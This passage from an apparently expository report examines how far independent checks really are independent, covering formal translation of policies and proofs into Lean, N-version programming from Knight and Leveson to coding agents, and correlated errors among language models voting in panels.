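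Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. In its strictest form, the system approved fewer than 11% of all answers. The rest include answers it rejected and ones it couldn't decide. An and colleagues defend this trade-off for businesses such as banks, where a wrong approval can do real harm and a person can review the other answers. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

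The three translations of an answer all rely on the same translation of the policy, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake in it. For example, the translation of an airline's refund policy contained two contradictory rules. One denied a refund to any passenger who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and the other gave a refund to anyone denied boarding. The original policy treated denied boarding as an exception to the first rule, but the translation left this out. After people spent several hours correcting the translation, the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and the two wrong approvals disappeared. The test had only 62 cases, and people had used some of them while making the corrections.

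Sometimes translations disagree because the text is ambiguous. The same airline offered a refund for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that treats persistent disagreement between translations as a sign that a requirement has more than one plausible reading. If a translator picks one reading without flagging the ambiguity, a later proof can succeed while checking the wrong requirement.

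In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett proposed a variation in which a model translates a statement into logic, translates the result back into ordinary language, and then formalizes it again. A solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This can reveal an unstable translation, but some errors could survive the round trip. If "some people with keys" becomes "everyone with a key" in the first step, the model will probably write "everyone" when it translates back, and the two formal versions will match.

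### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, the formal version often includes the whole proof. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, has a small core program called a kernel that checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. A vote among solvers gives no such guarantee, because any number of them can agree on a wrong answer. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement says what the author meant, so someone still has to check that.

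The invariant subspace problem shows how the two questions differ. It concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space, and Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace that contains only zero. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that the answer is no, along with a version in Lean.

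Anthropic's researchers read the argument and confirmed it. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), the company also warned that no automatic check had confirmed that the Lean statement matched the famous question rather than a weaker one. This was a real risk because mathematicians had already found such operators on Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1970s and 1980s. If the Lean statement had allowed any Banach space, a correct proof would only have repeated an old result.

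*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) dealt with the two questions separately. To check the proof, the auditors rebuilt it from the source files and ran it through three kernels written in different programming languages, all of which accepted it. They also confirmed that it had no unfinished steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms.

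To check the statement, the researchers expanded each definition until only terms from Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, remained. This confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. They then deleted the word "closed", which makes the claim false. The proof no longer worked, and they proved in Lean that the altered claim is false. These tests make it much less likely that the proof succeeded because of a badly written definition.

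Using three kernels cross-checks only the kernels. All three check the same formal statement, so they would all accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A human reader can recognize that the theorem is the right one but still miss a faulty step in the proof. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a walkthrough of Claude's construction for human readers.

In 2023, Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper arguing that every operator of this kind does have such a subspace, which contradicts Claude's theorem. A vote could easily have gone against the theorem, two to one, but the two papers count for little against a formal proof of the opposite. Go Check Yourself concluded that both papers must be wrong unless there is a fault in Lean or in Mathlib's definitions.

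A computer can sometimes help check the statement too. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis when Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof in November 2026. Two tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved matched Mathlib's statement, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Separate checkers then accepted the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines. The mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it. People still had to get Mathlib's statement right, which is a far smaller task than reading the proof.

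### Whether strong models still need a solver

The best argument for hybrid systems is that exact deduction is as reliable on long proofs as on short ones. On ProofWriter, LINC with GPT-3.5 was nearly perfect however many steps a problem needed, while GPT-3.5 reasoning in prose did no better than chance on problems that needed more than one. GPT-4 was much better in prose, but its accuracy also fell as the proofs got longer.

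*Position* (2026), a paper about constraint problems, argues that a better translator doesn't remove the need for a solver. If a model translates a proposal into Lean and the kernel checks it, the final verdict still comes from an exact program. If another language model is the judge, the verdict is only probably right, and even good judges exceed the 1% rate of wrong acceptances that the paper allows. The argument is convincing for the deduction, but the 1% limit would also have to cover translation errors. In the Amazon tests, even a check with three matching translations approved 1.8% of invalid answers.

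A counterargument is that strong models already reason well enough in words. GPT-4 reasoning in prose easily beat the solver on PrOntoQA. On FOLIO, LINC's advantage over chain-of-thought fell from 14.2 percentage points with the small model StarCoder+ to 7.7 with GPT-3.5, and with GPT-4, chain-of-thought was slightly ahead. The Amazon results also partly support this view. A single model judging in prose with extended reasoning approved more than three times as many valid answers as the strict logical system, and its approvals were almost as reliable.

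Later models have narrowed the gap further. In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues (*IFDNS*, 2026), GPT-4o reasoning in prose scored 79.9% on ProofWriter and 85.6% on FOLIO, about as well as Logic-LM had done with GPT-4, or better. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4o scored only 84.5% on PrOntoQA, where GPT-4 had scored 98.8% in the earlier tests. Symbolic help was still useful. Their system keeps the original text, so that translation loses no information, and adds logical consequences that a program has derived. With a vote over five answers, this raised GPT-4o's score on PrOntoQA from 86.5% to 97.8%.

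Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, compared general models with systems whose neural networks were specially trained to work with a symbolic program. As the general models grew, they closed much of the gap and sometimes did better. These models also passed their readings of the input to a symbolic program, so the result supports dropping the special training but keeping the program.

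They also found that the specially trained systems often reached the right answer from wrong inputs. On a test about family relationships, they looked at problems that only the trained system had solved and found that it hadn't read the relationships correctly in any of them. In one case it invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which happened to lead to the right answer. A correct answer from a solver therefore doesn't show that the translation was correct.

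For short logic puzzles, a solver probably adds little to the accuracy of today's best models. It can still be a useful check. On FOLIO, the prover didn't improve GPT-4's score, but an answer was considerably more trustworthy when the two agreed. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with a model from late 2026.

In research mathematics, AI developers now often publish a formal proof alongside the written one, which lets readers check the result without trusting the model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three, none of which had Lean code. OpenAI may have formalized the easier results, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The post also warns that readers should run further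 tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and nobody had yet done this systematically for many of these papers.

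## Whether independently written programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee analysed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a vote decides the output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced the idea in 1977, hoping that teams working separately would rarely leave the same faults in their programs. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a million.

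Some safety-critical systems used just two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways also used two programs for signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the programs gave different results. Neither program could outvote the other, but these systems could stop safely when the programs disagreed. The main danger was that both programs would make the same error.

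### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write the same program in Pascal. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The decision depended on 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

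Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every student got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results per input. It failed on an input if it crashed or any result differed from that of a carefully tested reference program.

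Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

To find out whether 1,255 joint failures were more than chance would produce, Knight and Leveson took each program's failure rate, p₁ to p_N, and assumed independence. The probabilities that no program fails on an input, that exactly one does, and that two or more do are then:

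P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p_N/(1 − p_N)]

P_joint = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Over n inputs, the expected number of joint failures is nP_joint. If the actual number is K, the test statistic is:

z = (K − nP_joint) / √(nP_joint(1 − P_joint))

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count would typically stray from its expected value by luck. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repeat, gives the expected number for the students' programs as about 127. The standard deviation was about 11, so z was about 100, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. A large z mainly shows that luck does not explain the overlap. The counts show its size more clearly, since the observed number was about ten times the expected one.

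Some pairs of programs failed on almost all the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have shared none. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the students can't have picked them all up from the same teachers.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ on a computer. Other students had to test whether three points lie on a straight line. They needed to check for angles of both 0 and 180 degrees, but handled only one of the two cases. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another only 37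 times, because the rest of their calculations differed. All 37 failures were on inputs where the first program also failed.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. Knight and Leveson (1990) quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

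The critics thought classroom programmers with no prescribed method had written poor programs, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's experiments, though they conceded Kelly's inputs may have been unusually difficult. Better evidence came from a NASA-led experiment at four universities, whose team included Kelly and used a process close to the one the critics recommended. That team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

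Avizienis and Lyu also reported a different result from their own study at UCLA, where only one pair was identical among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. But different faults can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't measure joint failures. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. Its specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the missile problem, and prescribed many of the algorithms. Knight and Leveson argued that this left the programmers less room to differ.

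Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure, which counted the whole group as failing if two of its three programs gave different wrong outputs, even though no wrong answer would win the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that is supposed to keep working has failed if it gives no answer. This is reasonable for an aircraft in flight, but less so for a railway signal, which can turn red and stop trains when the programs disagree.

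The distinction between joint failures and shared errors made no difference here. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results and got the same outcome. Each result is either true or false, so two programs that are wrong about the same result must give the same wrong answer. The joint failures that defeated a vote were therefore also shared errors.

Voting still reduced failures. The reply gives an average failure rate of about 40 per million for groups of three programs, roughly 17 times lower than the rate of about 700 per million for single programs. Based on the individual rates, groups of three would have failed only about once per million if the programs had failed independently.

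Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence could greatly overestimate the reliability of N-version programming. Their critics suggested a broader conclusion, but they didn't say the technique was useless, and they limited the result to the one problem they had tested. Critical aircraft systems are usually required to fail at most once in a billion hours, so an overestimate could be dangerous. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

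### The same problem for coding agents

N-version programming had mostly been limited to specialized systems because three programs cost about three times as much as one. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, have made extra versions cheap. In June 2026, Ron and colleagues gave the students' specification to five agents: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and OpenCode. Each of 23 combinations of agent and language model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust.

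Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output. The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. The table compares them with the students' programs. The random inputs came from different generators, so small differences between the columns may not mean much.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
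|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures per million, average program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Failures per million, average group of three | about 40 | 131 |

For the agents' programs, z was 29.2, which again rules out independence. More of the agents' programs than the students' were flawless, but the agents' groups of three did worse, probably because one fault was extremely common.

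The fault concerns two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs should have found the smallest circle that encloses all three points, but many calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. These are the same circle if no angle of the triangle exceeds 90 degrees. Otherwise, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is bigger.

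The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program that checks the circumcircle wrongly concludes that the points don't fit.

According to the published counts, 121 pairs among the 21 programs that ever failed did so on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if 16 of the programs share one set of failures and another two share a different set. So a third of all the programs in the experiment failed on an identical set of inputs, which evidently numbered 419. A fault that shows up 419 times in a million has about a 92% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests, which explains how so many of these programs passed.

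Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. I think the circle fault comes from difficulty, since the specification asks about a circle that contains the points, not one that passes through them. A fault in some of the Gemini programs is a better example of ambiguity. The specification is unclear about whether to compare the angle inside three points or the angle measured the other way around. As with the cosines in 1986, the choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the result when the program compares rounded numbers.

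### Changing the agent or the language

Within each language, the programs had 419 joint failures, whereas only 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal would be expected if the programs failed independently. To show whether mixing languages or agents reduced the overlap, the table compares the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

| Pair of programs | Pairs | Identical failures | No more overlap than chance |
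|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 52 | 34 (65%) | 6 (12%) |
| Different agents | 158 | 87 (55%) | 50 (32%) |
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) | 16 (25%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) | 40 (27%) |

Programs written by different agents were somewhat less likely to fail on exactly the same inputs, but using different languages made almost no difference. In both cases, more than half of the pairs still failed on the same inputs. The percentages are rough because a single program appears in many pairs and one large cluster dominates the results. "Same agent" also includes pairs that used different models, such as two versions of Claude inside Claude Code.

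### How much the vote was worth

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three from the 48 programs. They counted a group as failing on an input when at least two of its three programs failed on it. The groups failed on an average of 131 inputs per million, compared with 387 for single programs. Of the groups, 11,844 never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

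Most of those 11,844 groups couldn't have failed, however much the errors overlapped, because two flawless programs always outvote the third. With 27 flawless programs, there are 2,925 ways to choose three of them, and 351 × 21 = 7,371 ways to choose two of them and one of the other 21. The success of these 10,296 groups is not evidence of whether different programs make different mistakes.

The other 7,000 groups are a better test, because each contains at least two programs that sometimes failed. Only 1,548 of them, or 22%, never failed. By comparison, if two programs each failed independently on 419 of a million inputs, they would have an 84% chance of never failing on the same input. The 16 programs with identical failures account for most of the difference, because 4,400 groups include at least two of them and therefore fail on all 419 inputs.

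One very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, also accounts for much of the fall in the average. The other 47 averaged 173 failures, not far above the 131 for groups of three. Outvoting a bad program does help, since no group failed more than 419 times, but it requires only that the other two programs are usually right, not that they make different mistakes.

Choosing a good agent would have worked better than voting. All 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests were flawless, so any one of them did as well as the best group of three. Voting would still have reduced the risk of a bad choice for someone who didn't know this in advance.

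### Measuring overlap on many problems

Both experiments used a single specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, developed a method for comparing programs across many problems. They applied it to 224 programming-contest problems, with 12 language models, five programming languages and three prompt styles. They left out problems too easy or too hard to reveal differences, and discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests.

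Their method compares two programs at a time. If one fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T if the programs fail independently. The score is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation. For example, if two programs each fail four tests out of ten, they should share 1.6 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If they fail the same four, the score is (4 − 1.6)/0.8 = 3. Because the expected number accounts for how often each program fails, two weak programs don't get a high score just for failing often.

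On ordinary tests, the average score was 2.04, where 0 would mean independence, and the failures of about two thirds of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39. Part of that rise may come from the number of tests, because the highest possible score is 3 with ten tests and about 4.4 with about 20, the typical number of edge cases. The method also assumes that all tests of a given type are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty alone can make programs fail together, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that two programs contain the same fault.

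Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs and found shared causes even where the failures looked different. On one problem about how values connect across a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

Voting brought modest gains. On average, a single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, a vote among three 90%, and a vote among five 91%. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that voting among five programs achieved an overall share of 0.44 of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. This implies that voting would have raised the success rate to roughly 95% if failures had been independent.

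| Programs in the vote | Share achieved, three programs | Share achieved, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

### What a new author, language or algorithm buys

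When language models write the programs, using different models helps most. In the contest problems, voting among programs from different models achieved well over 1.5 times the share of the possible gain that voting among programs from one model did. The gain depended on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap of any pair, and votes among five of their programs achieved 69% of the possible gain. Some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97% of problems, slightly fewer than the 98% GPT-OSS solved alone.

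It is hard to predict which models will complement each other. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2026) suggested combining models trained mainly on text from different cultures, such as Chinese and American models. The contest results give little support for choosing models by nationality. Both models in the pair with the least overlap were American, while the pair of Claude 3 Haiku and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had one of the highest overlaps.

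Mixing programming languages helps less than mixing models. A different language can prevent faults that depend on the language, such as a mistake in a library or compiler, but an agent can confuse two circles as easily in Rust as in Pascal. Mixing languages helped somewhat more on the contest problems than on the missile problem, though still less than mixing models.

The effect of changing the algorithm is less clear, because none of these experiments assigned different algorithms to different programmers. Nogueira and colleagues came closest, with a prompt that asked for unconventional solutions. Mixing this prompt with the others barely reduced the overlap, perhaps because the models still solved the problems in much the same way.

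The faults suggest when a different algorithm would help. On one contest problem, many programs ran out of time on large inputs because they repeated a step thousands of times or more. A direct formula would have given the answer at once and avoided this failure. In the missile problem, a program that first checked whether the longest side could serve as the diameter would have avoided the circle fault. But a new algorithm can't correct a misunderstanding of the task, and it can introduce an error of its own, as comparing cosines did.

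All the programs in each experiment also started from the same specification. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect that this causes shared mistakes, but no known published study has tested it. A second specification might expose misreadings that a new programmer, language or algorithm would not, provided that someone else writes it from the original requirements.

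## Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Two language models built by different companies from different training runs tend to fail together less often than one model asked twice, but far more often than independent solvers would. Tests on mathematics, law, medicine and estimation mostly fit this pattern. In the programming-contest experiment, mixing models reduced shared failures between programs more than mixing languages or prompts did, yet coding agents from different companies still confused the same two circles.

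### What two models have in common

Companies train language models largely on public web text, so competing models learn from many of the same explanations, including wrong ones. Most companies also use the same basic network design, the transformer, and adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, which may encourage similar habits. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggested these three similarities as reasons why models make similar forecasting errors, but did not try to separate their effects.

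*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares 12,000 answers from four families of models about the features of 300 writing systems. The four families' answers departed from the expected rates in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The shared text may explain this, but a mistake in the expected rates would produce a similar pattern.

Users add another similarity when they give every model the same prompt. In experiments with panels of models, Liu gave every model the same instruction to solve the problem in numbered steps, so the solver changed but the method stayed much the same. Step-by-step reasoning can also narrow the range of answers. Althoubi found that switching on long reasoning cut the number of different answers a model gave to questions without fixed options to between 43% and 65% of what it had been. Those were repeated samples from single models,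 so we can't infer from them whether two reasoning models become more alike.

### How often wrong answers match

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. This rate is the probability s in the two-method formula. Their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

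| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Even two students who had never met would probably choose the same wrong option more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are tempting. But some pairs of models matched so often that tempting options can't be the whole explanation. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

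After allowing for other differences, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, roughly in the top sixth, matched more often than two average models, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm.

Kim and colleagues think newer models may be converging. Strong models may also choose the same answers marked wrong because they fail only on questions with a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect official answer. When the official answer is incorrect, two strong models match because they are both right.

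Agreement between strong models can still be better evidence than agreement between weak ones, because strong models are wrong less often. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5 and a 50% chance that their wrong answers match. When they agree, they are right 77% of the time. If their accuracy rises to 90% and the chance that their wrong answers match to 75%, with the same error correlation, they are right 95% of the time when they agree.

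### A panel of four models

The most favourable evidence for combining models comes from Liu. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The system then picked the candidate whose answer had the most support from those three, and broke ties using Qwen's most frequent answer. The table compares this method with self-consistency over Qwen's 12 answers. The last column shows how often at least one candidate was correct.

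| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Panel's choice | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

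On AIME 2024, the panel picked a correct candidate every time there was one. With only 30 problems, though, the 20-point gain comes from six of them. The gain of 7.2 points on OlympiadBench, a much larger set of competition problems, is sturdier evidence. (The AIME 2025 gain is doubtful, because another comparison in Liu's paper gives the same panel 33.3%, no better than self-consistency.)

The panel also did better than asking Qwen to score its own candidates, which got 30.0% on AIME 2024 and 62.2% on OlympiadBench. None of the four specially trained verifiers beat the panel on any of the four tests where Liu compared them, though one tied with it on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek wrote the candidates instead of Qwen, the panel again raised the AIME 2024 score by 20 points, from 63.3% to 83.3%.

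When the four models voted without having to choose from Qwen's candidates, they scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 43.3% for a vote over 32 of Qwen's own answers. Some of this gain comes from adding better models rather than from diversity. Removing Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel raised its score to about 77%, while removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%.

Liu therefore ran a fairer comparison that held the voters' average accuracy constant. It compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from one model, averaged over all four models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the mixed panels were still ahead by 13.3 points with two voters, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the gain almost disappeared, with differences between −0.8 and +3.6 points.

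Liu's explanation is that the models' errors on those two sets were already too similar. That fits AIME 2025 better than GPQA, where the error correlation fell from 0.60 for repeated answers to 0.46 for different models, but using different models still helped little. Averaged over five tests, the correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers, 0.52 for three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from four companies. Without AIME 2024, the last two averages are both 0.49.

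*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine companies. Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies than between models from the same company. On a mixture of standard tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

### When the whole panel is wrong together

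If every model gives the same wrong answer, their agreement looks exactly like agreement on a right one. Liu derived a formula for how often this should happen with M models:

tᴹ × (1 − a) × ((1 − a)k + 1)/(k + 1) × … × ((1 − a)k + M − 1)/(k + M − 1), where k = 1/ρ − 1

The models' average accuracy is a, and ρ is the average error correlation between pairs. The formula assumes that each problem has one especially tempting wrong answer, and t is the probability that a model gives this answer when it is wrong. So tᴹ is the chance that all M models choose the tempting answer, given that all are wrong. (Two wrong models match with probability t², which plays the part of s in the two-method formula.)

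The product of the other factors is the chance that all M models are wrong. The first of these factors is 1 − a, the chance that the first model is wrong. Each later factor is the chance that one more model is wrong, given that all the earlier ones were. These chances rise with each model because every failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard.

For example, if models are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, then k = 1 and two models are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of problems. Four models are all wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.73 × 0.8 = 7.0%. If t is 0.8, all four give the same wrong answer on 0.8⁴ × 7.0% = 2.9% of problems, compared with 0.07% if their errors were independent.

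Liu then compared the formula with the panel's actual answers. The comparison allowed each problem up to six tempting wrong answers, because assuming only one gave a rate of 41% for MMLU-Pro, nearly three times too high.

| Test | All four gave the same wrong answer | Rate from the formula | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 1.1% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 1.6% | 100% |
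| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K | 1.4% | 1.0% | 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.0% | 2.2% | 92.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 15.5% | 70.2% |

Liu concludes that shared errors are close to zero in competition mathematics and more common in science. But the rate of shared errors was higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA, and the perfect scores on AIME are based on only 16 unanimous answers. Estimating a, ρ and t requires graded answers, so anyone applying the formula to a new kind of problem must first grade a sample.

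Another limitation is that it uses an average correlation between pairs of models, which doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose that three models each fail on half of all problems, and that every pair fails together on a quarter, as independent models would. All three might fail together on a quarter of problems, or never. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. Chen counted these problems whether or not the models gave the same wrong answer.

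The panel's 36.9% on GPQA is suspiciously low, since guessing among four options would score 25%. According to Liu, the grader compared option letters. But the official answers quoted in the paper are numbers and phrases, and the prompt asked for a final answer without mentioning options. The models probably never saw the options, so the grader could have marked a correct answer wrong because it was worded differently.

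Liu's examples support this. Of the six GPQA questions on which the panel's unanimous answer was marked wrong, Liu found two where the models had given the official answer in a different form. On a third, they gave the energy per mole, while the official answer gave it per gram. All four models made a clearer mistake on a question about a particle accelerator, calculating 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. The two figures differ by a factor of √2, which suggests that every model made the same wrong assumption.

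If the models didn't see the options, GPQA's low rate of unanimous errors isn't evidence against Liu's view that fixed options lead models to the same wrong answers. The MMLU-Pro figures may have a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 85.0% on a sample of that test in Chen's measurement, but Liu's panel, which included the same model, scored 45.8%. If Liu's grader rejected correct answers, it would have counted models that agreed on a correct answer as sharing an error, so the 14.3% figure may be much too high.

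### When the best model beats the vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives the clearest example of a vote among models doing worse than the best single model. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

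The 15 models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of about 75%, and a majority vote did better than 11 of them. The paper's conclusion that majority voting doesn't help therefore holds only for someone who already knows which model is best. If the models' failures had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Shared errors account for much of the gap between that figure and the actual result. The vote did worse than the best model because accuracy varied widely and each weak model's vote counted as much as Gemini's.

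Some of the shared errors came from the questions. A few of the hardest questions were about a document that the models hadn't received, and one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. The models also tended to miss answers such as "both" or "none of the above".

In other tests, too, a vote rarely did much better than the best model.

| Test | Models voting | Best single model | Vote |
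|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Short programs (HumanEval+) | 4 | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Medicine | 12 | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| Bioengineering | 5 most accurate | 90.0% | 91.1% |

The row on programs comes from Liu, who grouped programs by their outputs instead of comparing written answers. For medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) also reports that the best result any group of the 12 models could have achieved was 89.4%, but finding that group required knowing the correct answers. The bioengineering result comes from *BioEVAL* (2026), where the weakest models made the most distinctive mistakes but were too inaccurate to improve a vote. A vote among the three most accurate models was only as accurate as the best model alone.

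A panel therefore has most to offer when its members are about equally good, or when nobody knows which one is best.

### How many independent solvers a panel is worth

For estimates that a system averages, we can express the cost of correlated errors as a number of independent solvers. Suppose that each of N estimates has an error with variance v, and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. With n independent estimates it would be v/n. These are equal when:

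n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

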